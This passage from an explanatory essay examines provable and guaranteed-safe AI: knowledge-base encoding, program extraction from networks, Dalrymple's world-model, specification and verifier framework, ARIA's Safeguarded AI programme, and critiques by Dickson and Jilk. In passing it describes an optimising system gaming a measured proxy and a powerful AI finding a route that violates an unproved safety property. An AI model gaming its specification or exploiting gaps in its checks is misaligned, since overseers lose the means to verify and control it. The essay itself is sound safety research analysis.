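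It is also a semantic encoding, but only under the closed-world assumption, which here counts every unrecorded allergy as absent. The network and the knowledge base then agree exactly. In ordinary logic, the knowledge base doesn't imply that Ann tolerates tetracyclines, but B is false in the network's only final state, so the network has a consequence that the knowledge base lacks. Applying the definition therefore reveals the assumption that caused the adviser's mistake about Sam.

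Further training can break an encoding. If training lowers the A-to-h weight from 1 to 0.9, the input to h becomes −0.1, and the network settles into a state where Ann is allergic but no warning appears. Many newer methods train the network with a penalty for breaking the rules instead of encoding them exactly. Their developers claim that the encoding becomes correct as the penalty approaches zero, but a small nonzero penalty still allows some violations.

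The encoding function also needs scrutiny, because if any function were allowed, someone could declare that every state of any network stands for S(L), and the network would pass both tests. Odense and d'Avila Garcez require a natural function, such as one unit for each statement, but leave the exact constraints to the application.

In this design, the knowledge base and the encoding function are explicit, and the proof shows that the weights agree with them. The remaining risk is mainly to accuracy, because a network can encode a false drug list perfectly. Further training also puts inference at risk again. The method only encodes a knowledge base into a network, so it doesn't recover the knowledge in an already trained language model.

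### Extracting programs from networks

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose going from the network to explicit code. Neural networks would still discover knowledge and algorithms, but the powerful systems that people deploy would generally be conventional programs. The proposal has four steps:

1. A network learns to do a task.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification for the task.
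3. An AI system turns what the network learned into readable code.
4. An AI system proves that the code meets the specification, and a small checker confirms the proof before the hardware runs the code.

They argue that networks are better than conventional programs at learning, because training can improve a network through many small adjustments to its weights, whereas a small change to a program usually breaks it. Once training has found a good algorithm, they say, conventional code could run it just as efficiently.

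Step 3 is the hardest to assess. An AI system could write down its own knowledge as code, as a physicist writes down a law of motion. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this may require human-level general intelligence, so it could come too late to be a safety measure. Alternatively, a second AI system could examine the first one's weights and work out its algorithm. Tegmark and Omohundro propose testing this by training a network on the output of a known program, such as the sorting method Quicksort, and checking whether the second system recovers that program or an equivalent one.

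So far the successes are small. In 2024, Michaud and colleagues automatically converted simple recurrent networks into Python programs. Each network had learned one algorithmic task, such as binary addition, and the method succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. In a 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He compares cats, which can't code, with people, who can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He gives no measurements of that share. The success rates he cites come from the vericoding study, so they are for programs written from a specification, not extracted from weights.

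General knowledge is a much harder target than binary addition. A specification for addition takes a line or two, but nobody has one for recognising a pedestrian or translating a letter. The knowledge behind these skills may also consist of millions of small regularities with no short description, in which case the code would be about as hard to read as the weights. Even the small transformer that picks the largest number contained many errors with no describable pattern.

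Extraction is more promising for knowledge that people can state. A clinic could ask a language model for the class of each of its 2,000 drugs, have a pharmacist correct the list, and put the corrected list into the adviser. The clinic would again have a knowledge base whose accuracy people can check, and a verified program to reason from it. The adviser would lose the other information in the model, such as the fact that "PCN" usually means penicillin.

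### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues combine explicit models and proofs in a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

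Suppose an AI system proposes a treatment plan for Ann. The world model gives the possible effects of each drug on her, and the specification requires the probability of a severe reaction to be below one in 10,000. The verifier must prove that bound before anyone carries out the plan. The AI system can remain a black box, because the proof is about the plan and its effects.

The three parts cover the five layers unevenly.

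| Layer | Where it appears in guaranteed safe AI | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | World model | The model is wrong about penicillin, or omits another drug Ann takes |
| Representation | World model and specification | "Severe reaction" leaves out a harm that matters |
| Inference | Verifier | The verifier accepts an invalid proof |
| Mapping | Sensors, records and checks during use | The plan is based on another patient's record |
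| Implementation | The software and hardware that run the system | The system carries out a different plan from the verified one |

The framework moves the knowledge base out of the AI system and into the world model, where people can inspect it. Proof can verify the inference layer and much of the implementation layer, as it could for the adviser. The largest remaining risk is usually that the world model is inaccurate, because it has to describe everything that bears on the specification.

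Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want in every context |
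| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated tests guided by the system's internal states | 10: a proven bound with a proof that people can read |

They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier of level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier may stop after a finite time, but it must determine how much it has left uncovered. At level 9, it gives a valid upper limit on the probability of failure. Ordinary formal proofs reach level 9, and people who trust the checker don't have to read them.

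A guarantee can be at a high level without being about something important. The proof of the adviser's code holds whatever is true about drugs, so it needs no world model and would be at level 5 on the first scale. But it covers only the program's answers. A claim about what happens to Ann needs a description of drugs and patients, which would be at a lower level.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of actions a person might take and requiring the proof to cover all of them. For example, the model could allow a nurse to give a dose on time, give it late or forget it. Nobody then has to predict which the nurse will do, but fewer plans can be proved safe as the set grows. If the set includes giving ten times the dose, almost no plan that uses a strong drug will pass.

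Harm is hard to define in a specification, so a developer may use a measurable substitute, such as the number of allergic reactions in patients' records. A system that optimises strongly for a low number might discourage staff from recording reactions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if a capable system will optimise for it.

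### What the projects have delivered

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this framework since 2024. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

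That plan has changed a lot. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected. ARIA cancelled a strand that would have developed specialised models, since he expected general ones to acquire many of the same abilities soon. Ammann, the new director, reports in the thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that £18 million went from that strand to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

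ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects that would have controlled physical systems, although the first round continues. One first-round team working on the supply of medicines has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified possible uses. It is now developing AI tools with industrial partners. This is groundwork for a world model, but ARIA does not report a proved guarantee for a system in use.

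The nearest results concern conventional software. Ammann cites the US defence programme that Fisher managed, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. That month, Tegmark reported that his team was verifying the messaging app Signal. These projects could protect people from attacks that use AI, but they do not bound the harm an AI system might do. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby called proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative", and results up to mid-2026 give little reason to disagree.

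### The dispute over proofs about the world

In 2024, Andrew Dickson published a critique of these proposals, and Omohundro replied in detail. Dickson first objects that proofs about physical outcomes are too weak, because at best they apply to rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

Omohundro replies that a proof doesn't have to predict a system moment by moment. His example is a weight on a spring. If the weight's mass is m, its speed v, its distance from its resting position x and the spring's stiffness k, the energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². Without friction, E stays constant, and friction only reduces it. So x can never exceed √(2E/k), even after a century. The proof about the hospital robot likewise holds for as long as its assumptions do.

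The reply refutes the claim that all such proofs cover only short periods, but a model can become wrong as springs wear out and floors get wet. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the probability that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but 37% for a million steps, which a robot that checks its distance ten times a second takes in about 28 hours. The real probability may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But a strong guarantee over a year would need either a far more reliable model or frequent checks that it still fits. A weaker form of Dickson's objection therefore still holds. Omohundro accepts that nobody can prevent every physical failure, and aims to bound the probability of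 such failures and limit the damage.

Dickson's second objection is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Like Hatfield-Dodds, he gives the example of deciding whether a DNA sequence could harm people. Supporters answer that a useful rule can be much simpler than the danger it guards against. Engineers could prove that a DNA-synthesis machine never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. That proof needs no model of the body, so it avoids Dickson's objection. But it gives no protection against a new pathogen, so the objection still holds against any claim that the machine's products are safe.

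Dalrymple and colleagues give two more general replies. The first is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker has to predict only one route to harm, while a guarantee has to cover every route. For example, a person might predict very well what happens when a container ship hits a bridge pier, as one did in Baltimore in 2024, even though the bridge's designers had left such a collision out of their calculations. The second reply is that a world model makes assumptions explicit, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

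The third objection is that even a perfect theory of chemistry can't predict how Ann will react to a new drug without detailed measurements of her body, which doctors don't have. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. They would infer those facts from observations and allow generously for uncertainty. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose using sensors that detect tampering and checking that several sensors agree. Those measures help where the relevant quantity is measurable, such as a robot's distance from a wall. The objection still stands for most medical outcomes, because making a thermometer tamper-proof doesn't enable it to detect an allergy.

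David Jilk argues from the theory of computation that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and every standard of behaviour, whether the agent meets the standard. Omohundro replies that nobody needs such a procedure. Engineers can design systems to be verifiable, require an AI system to supply a proof with each program it writes, and refuse to run anything without one. This fully answers the point about computation, but it means rejecting some safe programs that lack a proof, and critics doubt that companies would accept that. Jilk also argues that proof cannot validate outcomes in the physical world, and designing better programs does not remove that limit.

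Tegmark and Omohundro argue from logic for the opposite conclusion, that proof is the only route to guaranteed control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find. But the theorem implies only that the axioms allow a violation, and the axioms may leave out a fact that makes the violation impossible in the real world. Before the nurse reviewed Sam's allergies, nobody could prove from the clinic's records that doxycycline was safe for him, but it may have been safe. If a computer has a finite number of states and a complete description, a true property of it has a proof, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find.

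The last dispute is over whether AI will help with formal verification early enough to matter. Dickson expects it to help only when it is too late, and Omohundro calls this the biggest challenge for the approach. AI systems have since become useful at writing proofs, and ARIA cancelled its own model development partly because it expected them to keep improving, so Dickson now looks too pessimistic about the timing. But ARIA also reports that rapid progress disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not be openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that must pass through it, and anyone who can download a powerful model can run it without one.
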